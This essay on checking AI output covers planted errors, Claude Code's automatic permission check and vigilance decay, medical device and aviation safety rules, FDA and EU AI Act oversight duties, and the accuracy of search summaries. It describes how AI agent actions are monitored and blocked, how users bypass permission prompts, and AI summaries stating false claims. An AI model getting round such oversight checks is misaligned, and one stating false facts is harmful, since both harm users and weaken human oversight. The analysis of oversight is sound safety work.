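Software can also check an output before the user sees it, and block or correct it. This works best for errors that a designer can describe in advance. Unlike a tired reviewer, a drug-interaction check will catch the ibuprofen every time, provided the medication list is complete and the interaction is in its database. But it won't detect that the draft fails to account for the patient's black stools.

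*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested fixed rules and AI judges on a tool that answers questions from a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. The four fixed-rule checks withheld every planted error of the kind they targeted, while the checks that relied on an AI's judgement withheld 70% to 90%.

These figures make the system look much better than it was. It withheld only 43.7% of the tool's own wrong answers, along with a third or more of the *correct* ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the system withholds 35% of the correct ones. It would withhold 87 wrong answers and 280 correct ones. Users would lose more than a third of the answers, and the share of wrong answers among the rest would fall only from 20% to about 18%. A provider that tested the system only on planted errors would not have discovered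 this.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A system can also send doubtful outputs to a person instead of withholding them, and let the rest through. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, does something similar. It used to ask for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic check now examines the agent's actions on several subscription plans and blocks risky ones, such as those that destroy data. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

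Before making this change, Anthropic compared the automatic check with human review. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%.

The automatic check blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, and the testers refused six that it let through. Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

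Anthropic sells this product, and the trial probably made human review look worse than it is. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage their own projects. People may take more care on their own computers. Still, the gap is so large that these factors are unlikely to explain all of it.

Routing can also make the remaining human checks more effective. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, or one in 20. If the system sends the doctor 100 drafts that include 35 of the wrong ones, about one in three contains an error, and a doctor who keeps finding errors has good reason to keep looking. But the other 15 wrong drafts go out without a human check. Three of Ahuja's 20 set-ups had this problem. A hospital should have someone check a random sample of the drafts the system doesn't send to the doctor, to estimate how many errors it is missing.

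### Planting known errors

Airports use a method called threat image projection to test baggage screeners during their normal work. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software shows a message that the weapon was fictional, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports the miss. The airport can use the results to estimate each screener's detection rate. The fictional weapons also make threats less rare, which should help counteract the low-prevalence effect. The messages give screeners feedback that real bags seldom provide.

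The same method could measure how well people check AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then reviewed the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. A reviewer's measured detection rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. Copying mistakes the tool has made would give a fairer estimate than inventing obvious ones.

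Judging one person also takes many planted errors. If a doctor catches 18 out of 30, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. A hospital could learn more by pooling all its doctors' results to compare two versions of the screen than by ranking the doctors.

The experiments described here planted errors for a short time to measure people or software. They didn't test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers of AI output alert for months, as it is supposed to do for baggage screeners.

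Planting errors in text is also more dangerous than adding them to X-ray images. No bomb gets on the plane when a screener misses a fictional one, but a planted sentence about ibuprofen that a doctor misses will reach the patient unless the tool blocks the message. Suppose a hospital plants errors in ten of every 1,000 drafts and doctors catch half. If a software fault disabled the block, five extra wrong replies would go out for every 1,000 drafts. Even if the block worked, a doctor could copy the error into a letter or repeat it from memory on the phone.

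Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the text that testers saw, so a dangerous command never ran when a tester approved it. A hospital could plant whole messages from invented patients, so that a wrong reply wouldn't reach a real one. This would take up doctors' time, though, and they might recognise that the patient wasn't theirs. Doctors might also dismiss a real error as another test. They need to learn immediately whether an error was planted, so that they report the real ones.

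### How procedures decay

Claude Code's permission requests show that people can become less careful with a check they have to repeat many times a day. In the trial with planted commands, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later article. These approval rates are weaker evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful user would have approved those too.

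By contrast, users reject 39% of the agent's *plans*. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, because there are many reasonable ways to write a program. But a plan comes up less often than a command and covers more of the work, so users probably give it more attention. A tool is likely to work better if it asks users a few important questions rather than many trivial ones.

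People also remove checks altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The software company Gusto adopted the automatic check because frequent requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing them entirely.

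In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six obstacles on 24 people, who adapted in a similar way. One design made users hold down four keys to read the chatbot's answer. Another required prompts of at least 20 words, and the researchers had to block repeated sentences because people could easily pad their prompts. All six increased workload and time. Whether an obstacle kept people involved in the task or merely got in their way depended on their goals and how they worked.

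People may still perform a mandatory check without thinking. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, warn that such checks can become ceremonial, though they didn't measure how often this happens. A ceremonial check can be worse than none because colleagues may rely on the record that someone reviewed the output. Planting errors is one of the few ways a manager can tell whether someone checked the output or only signed off on it.

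Slow procedures can also drive people to other tools. A doctor who has to complete five steps for every reply can paste the patient's message into a public chatbot, which lacks the medication list and the hospital's safeguards. Suppose a strict procedure reduces the share of wrong replies from 2.6% to 1.5%. If a third of the drafting then moves to a public chatbot and 5% of those replies go out wrong, the overall share rises to about 2.7%, but the hospital's own figures would show only the drop to 1.5%.

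### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Errors it catches | Time it takes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% (Buçinca and colleagues), but also used less good advice | One extra judgement per case | Short answers that the user can work out alone |
| Pause | Some overreliance when trust is high | About ten seconds each time | Rare actions that are hard to reverse |
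| Written reasons | Students rejected 59% of flawed suggestions instead of 35% (Tao and colleagues) | About 22 seconds per item | A few important decisions |
| Second reader | Errors that the first reader misses for different reasons | A second full check | Costly errors, with sources to check against |
| Automatic rule | Nearly all errors of the kind it covers, and no others | None for the user, unless it blocks sound output | Errors that a designer can define in advance |
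| Routing to a person | Depends on how well the system recognises risky cases | Less than checking everything | Large volumes with few risky cases |
| Planted errors | Measure detection, with an uncertain effect on alertness | One extra check for each planted error | Long series of similar outputs that the tool can safely intercept |

The percentages come from different tasks, so we can't use them to tell which measure is best overall. Most of these steps are too slow for outputs whose errors users can easily undo. Where errors are serious, the order of the measures matters. A hospital could first run every draft through a drug-interaction rule, then ask doctors for a written decision only on drafts with a clash, and plant a few errors to test whether doctors are thinking those decisions through. Doctors would face far fewer forced steps than if the tool questioned them about every draft,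 and each step would come with a specific reason to look.

Anthropic still recommends that users of its automatic checks review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. Its trial suggests that they will do this well only if the tool hasn't already asked them to approve 50 harmless commands.

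## Design rules where a missed error can injure or kill

Medical device standards rank measures such as rules, pauses and second readers, and device makers are expected to work down the list, whereas a hospital can combine them more or less as it likes. The ranking is useful for AI tools in any safety-critical setting, including tools that no regulator treats as medical devices.

### Why warnings come last

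Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, manufacturers should first remove a hazard through the design itself if they can, then add protection against whatever hazard is left, and only then rely on warnings and training. The FDA's 2016 guidance gives examples of each, such as a connector that can't fit the wrong part, a low-battery alert and a caution in the manual. The usability standard IEC 62366-1, which the consultancy Johner Institute lists as recognised by the FDA, applies the same order to user interfaces. In the EU, Annex I of the medical device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), makes the order binding on manufacturers.

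Warnings rank last because they work only if the user remembers them at the right moment. The FDA adds that the label may not be at hand and that training fades. A connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube works without the user having to remember anything. Some users also know the warning and ignore it. The FDA describes a test of a blood glucose meter in which several people skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but explained, "that's just not how I do it," so a clearer warning probably would not have changed their minds.

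By this ranking, a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes is among the weakest measures. An alert that appears only when a draft message names a drug that clashes with the patient's record ranks higher, because the FDA counts alerts about hazardous conditions as protection. Blocking the message protects the patient better than an alert, because a doctor can dismiss an alert.

As one example of safe design, the FDA suggests automating functions that people often get wrong by hand. A drafting tool automates a task, but it also requires the doctor to check the draft, which people also get wrong. Its maker therefore has to analyse the checking as carefully as the maker of an infusion pump analyses how a nurse sets the dose.

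### A use-error analysis of the drafting tool

A use-error analysis of the tool that drafts replies to patients would start with the users and their surroundings. Doctors and nurses use it between appointments, amid interruptions, with dozens of messages waiting and a manager who expects the drafts to save time. The analyst would then list their tasks, work out how someone could get each one wrong, and rate the worst harm that could realistically follow. The rating should assume that nobody catches the error.

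| Task | Foreseeable use error | Worst realistic harm | Measures, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's message | The doctor reads only the draft and misses the black stools | Death from internal bleeding | Ask about danger signs on the message form; highlight unanswered symptoms; train doctors |
| Compare the draft with the record | The doctor overlooks the warfarin | Serious bleeding | Keep drug names out of drafts; block clashes; train doctors |
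| Edit the draft | The doctor mistypes a dose | Overdose | Copy doses from the prescription; block doses outside the usual range; warn |
| Send the reply | The doctor sends the draft unread | Any of the above | Leave out "approve all" buttons; require the doctor to fill in blanks; warn |
| Confirm an appointment | The doctor misses a wrong date | A late cancer check-up | Copy the date from the booking system; block mismatches; warn |

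The last row looks harmless, but the FDA counts compromised medical care as harm, so even an appointment date can make a task critical.

To prevent errors like the missed black stools, the form where patients type their messages could ask about black or bloody stools, chest pain and trouble breathing. Any message with a "yes" would go straight to a nurse without the tool producing a draft, so there would be no fluent reply about knee pain to distract anyone. Some patients will tick the wrong box, so the tool could also highlight symptoms that the draft doesn't address and hold the reply until the doctor has dealt with each one. Training doctors to look for omissions is the easiest measure, but it should be considered last, to cover what the other two miss.

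To discourage doctors from sending drafts unread, the maker can leave out any button that approves several at once. The drafts can also have a blank wherever the reply needs a drug or a dose, and the tool can block sending until every blank is filled. A hurried doctor might still type the wrong drug, but would have to choose one before sending drug advice.

Rating the harm an error could cause requires medical knowledge. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026), seven oncologists examined 50 AI-written documents that explained a specialist panel's findings to cancer patients in plain German. They classified each error by type (factual error, omission, unnecessary content or poor language) and by severity (minor, major or critical). A single critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, made a document unacceptable.

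Five of the 25 documents the model wrote from instructions alone contained a critical error. When the researchers added expert-written examples to the instructions, most automatic quality scores improved, but ten of 25 documents contained a critical error. With so few documents, the difference could be chance. Still, a provider that relied on the automatic scores would have chosen the version that looked more dangerous to the oncologists. The oncologists also thought the documents would take little effort to edit, so a draft can seem nearly finished and still be unsafe.

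Pakull and colleagues' software forced the model to follow a fixed template, so clinicians had to review only the parts that varied. A drafting tool could do the same.

### What a test with 15 people can show

The next step is to plant faulty drafts in a realistic test inbox and watch how people handle them amid realistic distractions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so doctors and nurses would probably need separate tests. Testers shouldn't ask participants to think aloud, since people don't do that at work, and the maker's employees shouldn't normally take part.

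Fifteen people can find most of the faults in a design. In a study that the FDA cites, groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems with a piece of software on average, and never less than 90%. But 15 people are far too few to establish a detection rate. Suppose each of 15 doctors meets one dangerous draft and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this perfect result is

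(1 − p)^15

If doctors missed about 18% of dangerous drafts, all 15 would still catch theirs 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the perfect result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 18%. A single miss among the 15 would raise that limit to about 28%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, 299 doctors would each have to catch their draft.

Giving 15 doctors 20 dangerous drafts each would produce 300 results, but these would be less informative than one result from each of 300 doctors. One careless doctor could account for many of the misses, and doctors who keep seeing dangerous drafts are likely to become more alert than they would be at work.

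The FDA intends these tests to help testers find and fix the part of the interface that caused an error, not to measure how often people make errors. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Interviews reveal that the options on the screen confused them, the maker redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test. Likewise, if one doctor misses the error in a draft, testers should interview that doctor and change the tool, even if the other 14 doctors caught theirs.

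The maker then has to judge the remaining risk. Suppose the form, the blanks and the drug-interaction rule still let 20 dangerous drafts a year reach the doctors of a large hospital. If the doctors missed 18% of them, three or four would reach patients. If they missed two thirds, as doctors did with planted errors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, about 13 would. Halving the number of dangerous drafts would halve the number that reach patients, whatever the true miss rate is.

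The remaining risk needn't be zero. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks makers to explain why further changes to the interface wouldn't help or aren't practical, and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. In a later draft guidance, it accepted that removing every risk from use may be neither necessary nor practical.

Replacing the AI model reopens the question of whether the safeguards work. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the final guidance lets makers of some modified devices justify not running a new test if they have objective evidence that their existing safeguards still work. A drug-interaction rule should meet that condition easily, because it works the same way whichever model wrote the draft. A doctor's detection rate may change, because the new model's errors may be rarer or harder to see.

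### When the expected response doesn't come

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a good reason to assume that nobody catches the error, even if this may seem unfair to doctors who check carefully. Two of these airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly.

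When Boeing assessed this danger, it assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it immediately, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed that assumption. On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the rating determined which safety requirements the system had to meet.

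Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the nose-down movement. In the accidents, the same faulty reading also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shakes the control column. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. On the Indonesian flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, but the last few only partly.

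A different crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the automatic adjustment. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It stressed that it didn't analyse the pilots' actions in its report, so the report can't show how much those actions contributed to the crashes, but its criticism of the safety assessment doesn't depend on that.

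An analyst assessing a drafting tool could easily repeat Boeing's reasoning by assuming that the doctor will catch the ibuprofen, rating the hazard as minor, and then seeing no need for a drug-interaction rule. A test that plants one wrong draft in an otherwise quiet inbox has the same weakness as Boeing's simulation. A realistic test would include simultaneous problems, such as several wrong drafts, a blank medication list and error messages covering part of the screen, which could all occur if the tool lost its connection to the patients' records.

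The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and develop ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had noted that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* explains that US law now restricts the operation of 737 MAX aircraft that lack certain improvements to their crew alerts.

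US aviation regulations already treat some crew error as normal. Section 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), dates from 2013 and requires cockpit equipment, as far as practicable, to help crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The rule excludes malice, recklessness, duress and slips in manual flying. The European version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, is also written on the assumption that the crew acts in good faith. Device makers draw a similar line between use error and abnormal use.

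"Manage" covers more than preventing errors. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the advice that accompanies the US rule, aims to make design-related errors rarer and to help crews detect and deal with the rest. A drafting tool could similarly wait ten minutes after the doctor presses "send" before delivering each reply. During that time, software could run slower checks and the doctor could still take the reply back. The delay would rarely matter for non-urgent messages.

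### Watching the person who checks

Partly automated cars steer and brake by themselves but need a driver who watches the road and can take over at once. Much of the driver's work is checking, and the car usually drives well enough for attention to drift. Early systems measured attention by sensing slight force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that a game on his phone had probably distracted him, and that force on the wheel was a poor measure of attention.

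Many newer systems use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. UN Regulation No. 171, which governs this kind of driver assistance in Europe and many other countries, requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. The car must escalate its warnings if the driver stays inattentive, and drivers who repeatedly fail to respond can be locked out of the system for the rest of the trip.

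A doctor can click "approve" on a draft without paying attention, just as a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without paying attention. A drafting tool could get better evidence by recording whether the doctor opened the patient's message and how long the draft stayed on the screen. These records can show that a doctor didn't check the draft, but they can't show that the doctor did, because someone can look at a draft for a minute without thinking about the patient's warfarin.

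The lockout is probably the most useful part to copy. If a doctor sends ten drafts faster than anyone could read them, the tool could stop offering drafts for the rest of the session. The doctor would lose some time but would have to read the patients' messages to answer them. Like any obstacle, this could push doctors towards a public chatbot, so a hospital would have to watch for that.

### The American exemption for advice that doctors can review

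US law gives software makers a reason to leave the final decision to a doctor. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. That version had replaced guidance from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

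To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work from the kind of medical information that doctors discuss with each other or their patients, and it must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

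For this independent review, the FDA recommends that makers state what information the software needs, explain in plain language how it works and report how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. The FDA wants the most important information first, so that doctors aren't overloaded, and notes that some makers may need to run usability tests.

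The FDA connects this condition to automation bias, which it says gets worse in urgent situations because users have no time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore can't qualify, and a program that warns of sepsis or stroke remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A doctor with an hour to answer 40 routine messages has 90 seconds for each, as little time as for an urgent decision, even if none of the messages is urgent.

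Whether a drafting tool qualifies for the exemption would depend on what it drafts and what it shows the doctor. A tool that sent the same advice directly to patients would not qualify, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. Alerts about drug interactions can qualify, which makes one of the best protective measures easier to add.

The exemption is weak because it depends on whether a doctor *could* review the advice. The FDA doesn't ask for evidence that doctors do so, or that they catch errors when they do. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source link, and software could meet the FDA's condition with excellent documentation that hardly anyone reads. Doctors have more training and responsibility than those participants, and full regulation could delay useful tools. But the exemption relies on careful users for the products that the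 FDA examines least.

### The European duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act deals with human checking more directly. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It lists much the same measures as the medical device rules, from safer design to information and training, but does not state an order of priority. Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers about the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks so that they can interpret its output.

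Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware that they may be prone to automation bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission may also limit these articles where product law protects people equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify such cases.

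AI-enabled medical devices remain subject to the Act's high-risk rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Those rules would generally apply to the drafting tool only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is not enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI, but planted errors still misled them. A doctor who knows about automation bias may still not know which draft is wrong. In the ranking for medical devices, awareness belongs with warnings and training. The 2026 amendment also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level.

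Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could read it more strictly. The provider would then have to show that overseers catch errors, for instance by planting some and measuring what share they find. The Act doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so it's unclear how a provider would know it had done enough.

The Act goes beyond awareness for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A regulator can verify that the second check took place, although two people can still make the same mistake, as earlier examples showed.

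### Tools with too many uses to list

The drafting tool has only a handful of tasks, so one table can cover them. People ask a general chatbot about topics as varied as knee pain, tax and poetry, and no analyst could list everything they might do with the answers. Providers could reasonably object that a method designed for infusion pumps doesn't fit a general chatbot.

An analyst can, however, start from the harm by using fault tree analysis, a method in the FDA's 2016 guidance that works backwards from a harmful event to its possible causes. The ways an answer could kill someone are much easier to list than the ways people could use a chatbot. They include a wrong drug or dose, a missed emergency, and instructions that lead someone to mix dangerous chemicals at home. If the harm is bleeding from a drug interaction, the provider could cover thousands of differently worded questions by making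 the model ask what else the person takes before it names a painkiller.

European lawmakers already expect providers of general-purpose AI tools to analyse some dangerous uses, even when the tools have countless others. From 2 December 2026, the European Union bans AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around their safeguards. The parallel is imperfect because the ban mainly concerns deliberate abuse rather than missed errors.

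A deployer can also narrow the problem by limiting a general model to one use. A hospital that uses the model only for replies to patients knows the users, the tasks and the records, so it can draw up the table itself. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that puts a general tool to a high-risk use its provider didn't intend can become subject to the provider's duties.

The objection is much stronger when people use a public chatbot on their own. The provider can't see their medical records, doesn't know whether they'll act on the answer and can't easily run tests with a representative sample of users. It will learn of some dangers only from incident reports. For the dangers it can foresee, it should assume that nobody checks the answer. If someone hasn't said what other medicines they take and won't say when asked, the chatbot can refer them to a pharmacist instead of naming a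 painkiller.

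## Everyday tools where most errors cost little

Search summaries, writing aids, recommendations and casual chat need safeguards that take hardly any effort until something goes wrong. The safeguards that suit a doctor's inbox would make a search engine tedious to use. If a restaurant summary made diners type the name of the city before it showed them the opening hours, this would probably catch a mix-up between two restaurants with the same name. But if the typing took five seconds and people searched a million times a day, they would spend almost 1,400 hours a day typing, nearly always without preventing an error.

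### Undo instead of approval

A writing aid can ask users to approve each change, or it can make the change and let them undo it. Approving takes time on every change, but undoing takes time only when the user notices a mistake. Suppose 2% of changes are wrong, approving a change takes three seconds, undoing one takes ten, and users notice 60% of the mistakes either way. Approval then takes three seconds per change, while undo averages 0.12 seconds (0.02 × 0.6 × 10), and the same number of mistakes get through. Approval would be quicker only if more than half of the changes were wrong.

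Undo works less well when mistakes come to light late. Let *s* be the share of errors that users notice in time to reverse them, and *u* the cost of reversing one. As before, *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate when the tool asks first, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *k* the cost of checking. Asking first is better if

e × (d − s) × L > k − e × s × u

Suppose the tool sends emails, and people notice only 10% of the mistakes before the recipient reads the message. With the other numbers unchanged, asking the user first saves time overall if each mistake wastes more than about five minutes. An "undo send" button that works for 30 seconds can help if the user quickly spots a wrong recipient, but not if a wrong date goes unnoticed until the recipient asks about it the next morning. Leaving the email as a draft gives the user more time to notice mistakes and adds no step, because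 the user would have to press "send" anyway.

Writing aids can also show users what has been left out, which most tools can't, because the user's original text is available for comparison. If the aid shortens a notice and drops the "not" from "do not park here", a display that strikes through deleted words will show that the word is gone.

Someone who only reads a restaurant summary has nothing to undo, so the tool has to make a mistake visible before they set off, preferably in something they would read anyway. For example, "Open Mondays, 600 km away" would show them that the summary is for the wrong restaurant. When recommending restaurants, the tool can offer several so that the diner can quickly skip a bad one.

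A small cue can help when the tool has a specific reason for doubt, such as two restaurants with the same name. In the earlier example, summaries were wrong 5% of the time and a mistake cost $10, so a check that took 50 cents' worth of effort and caught 80% of errors wasn't worthwhile. Suppose the tool marks a tenth of its summaries as doubtful, and these contain 70% of the errors. Marked summaries are then wrong 35% of the time, and checking one saves $2.80 on average. Checking an unmarked one saves only 13 cents, so the diner can reasonably skip those checks.

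None of this helps people who never use the tool. After Google's AI summary included a false claim that Anna Mae's bakery was closing, the bakery's owner spent days correcting it by phone and in person, according to PPC Land's *Google AI overview forces Anna Mae's bakery to deny fake July 31 closing*. Google can delete a false claim, but people who have already read it won't know it was deleted.

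### Notices, links and terms of use

Google puts the line "AI responses may include mistakes" under every AI answer in its search results, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Chatbots have carried similar lines for years. In *AI Disclaimers*, the blogger mvark (2024) recorded that Gemini and Claude showed reminders to double-check responses, while ChatGPT's read "Check important info", which leaves users to decide what is important. The economist Gans, in *What is the optimal level of hallucination?*, complains that such warnings offer no guidance on how to check.

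Uxcel, which teaches product design, says these notices are usually small, pale and the same for every topic. It adds that tools for summarising text, suggesting replies or correcting grammar rarely have them. Leaving them out seems reasonable for grammar correction, because users know what they meant to write, but is harder to defend for summaries, because readers may not have read the original.

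Source links are now standard in search summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found at least one link in each of 7,583 Google summaries, with a median of eight. Most people open few links or none, and reading eight pages to check one answer would take longer than an ordinary search.

Some products also offer a check on request. In 2023, Google gave its chatbot a button that searched the web for the statements in an answer and highlighted those for which it found similar or conflicting pages. This suits everyday use because only people who want the check spend time on it. But the search could easily confirm the hours of the wrong restaurant. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's notice and its encouragement to double-check as an example for designers.

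The terms of use require much more of users than the notices do. In a version that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded as updated in March 2026, OpenAI's terms require users to check output for accuracy before they use or share it. Google tells people not to use Gemini in place of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Output Accuracy Disclaimer*. Microsoft's terms went further and described its assistant Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft has confirmed this wording needs updating.

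Under Microsoft's terms, using Copilot counts as declaring that you have read and understood them, but designers shouldn't assume that users have. A diner who followed OpenAI's terms exactly would phone the restaurant after every answer, and the break-even rule shows that this is usually wasted effort. The same terms contain no extra help for someone asking about warfarin.

### How accurate search summaries are

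Many people read only the AI summary. Ortiz (2026) admits in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* to usually trusting it, despite covering AI as a reporter.

The most widely quoted accuracy figure comes from Oumi, a start-up that tested Google's summaries for the New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions with known answers, and had an AI model judge whether each summary contained the right answer. The Decoder reports that 85% of summaries contained it in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model that writes them.

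Only 39% of the newer summaries were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a cleaned-up version made by Google. That addresses the wrong answers, but not the objection that the questions don't resemble real searches.

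Xu and colleagues used more realistic searches. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they entered 55,393 trending queries into Google, about half of them on sport. An AI model split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and didn't mention 7.0%. For the rest, the pages contradicted one another. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

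Oumi found support for only 67% of claims. It asked harder questions than Xu and colleagues did, and it compared claims with the short passages that Google had linked to, while they used the full text of the pages.

The 11% figure for claims without clear support probably overstates the problem. The researchers couldn't read cited social media posts and videos, and if those supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could compare them with the claims. But this kind of test might well pass the diner's Monday hours, since they match a real page.

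Unsupported claims seem to cluster in some summaries. The average summary contained about 13 claims, so if the unsupported ones were spread at random, only about 22% of summaries would have none, but 42% had none. Weather searches explain part of the clustering. Still, it could help designers, because a cue on a few bad summaries could cover many of the errors.

An audit of local recommendations comes closer to the restaurant example. In *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, Rijo (2026) describes the research firm Empirank's check of 1,257 factual claims about 182 businesses that an OpenAI model with web search had recommended. Only 24 claims (1.9%) were wrong, but they affected 20 businesses (11%). Another 38% of claims were impossible to confirm or refute. AI agents did the quality control, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

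Ordinary search may still be better for finding a restaurant. According to Near Media's *Search Beats AI*, the marketing software company Birdeye ran 2,400 "near me" prompts in Illinois, and Google and Bing gave the best results. AI tools returned businesses that had closed or never existed, errors the search engines didn't make. All of these tests are at least a few months old, and newer models may do better.

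### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Chatbots used to say fairly often that they were not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 typical patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and excluded suggestions to see a doctor.

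The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline continued every year. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, since one of the four 2025 models included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

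Across all years, questions about medication safety and drug interactions drew the fewest disclaimers, at 2.5%. The question about ibuprofen belongs in this group.

A newer study suggests that disclaimers have disappeared from many models but not all. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Overall, 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified. The rate was below 2% for 21 models but 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, with no clear trend from older to newer models.

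The figures from the two studies aren't comparable. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers in the first study, but in no more than 24% for any group of askers in the second, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

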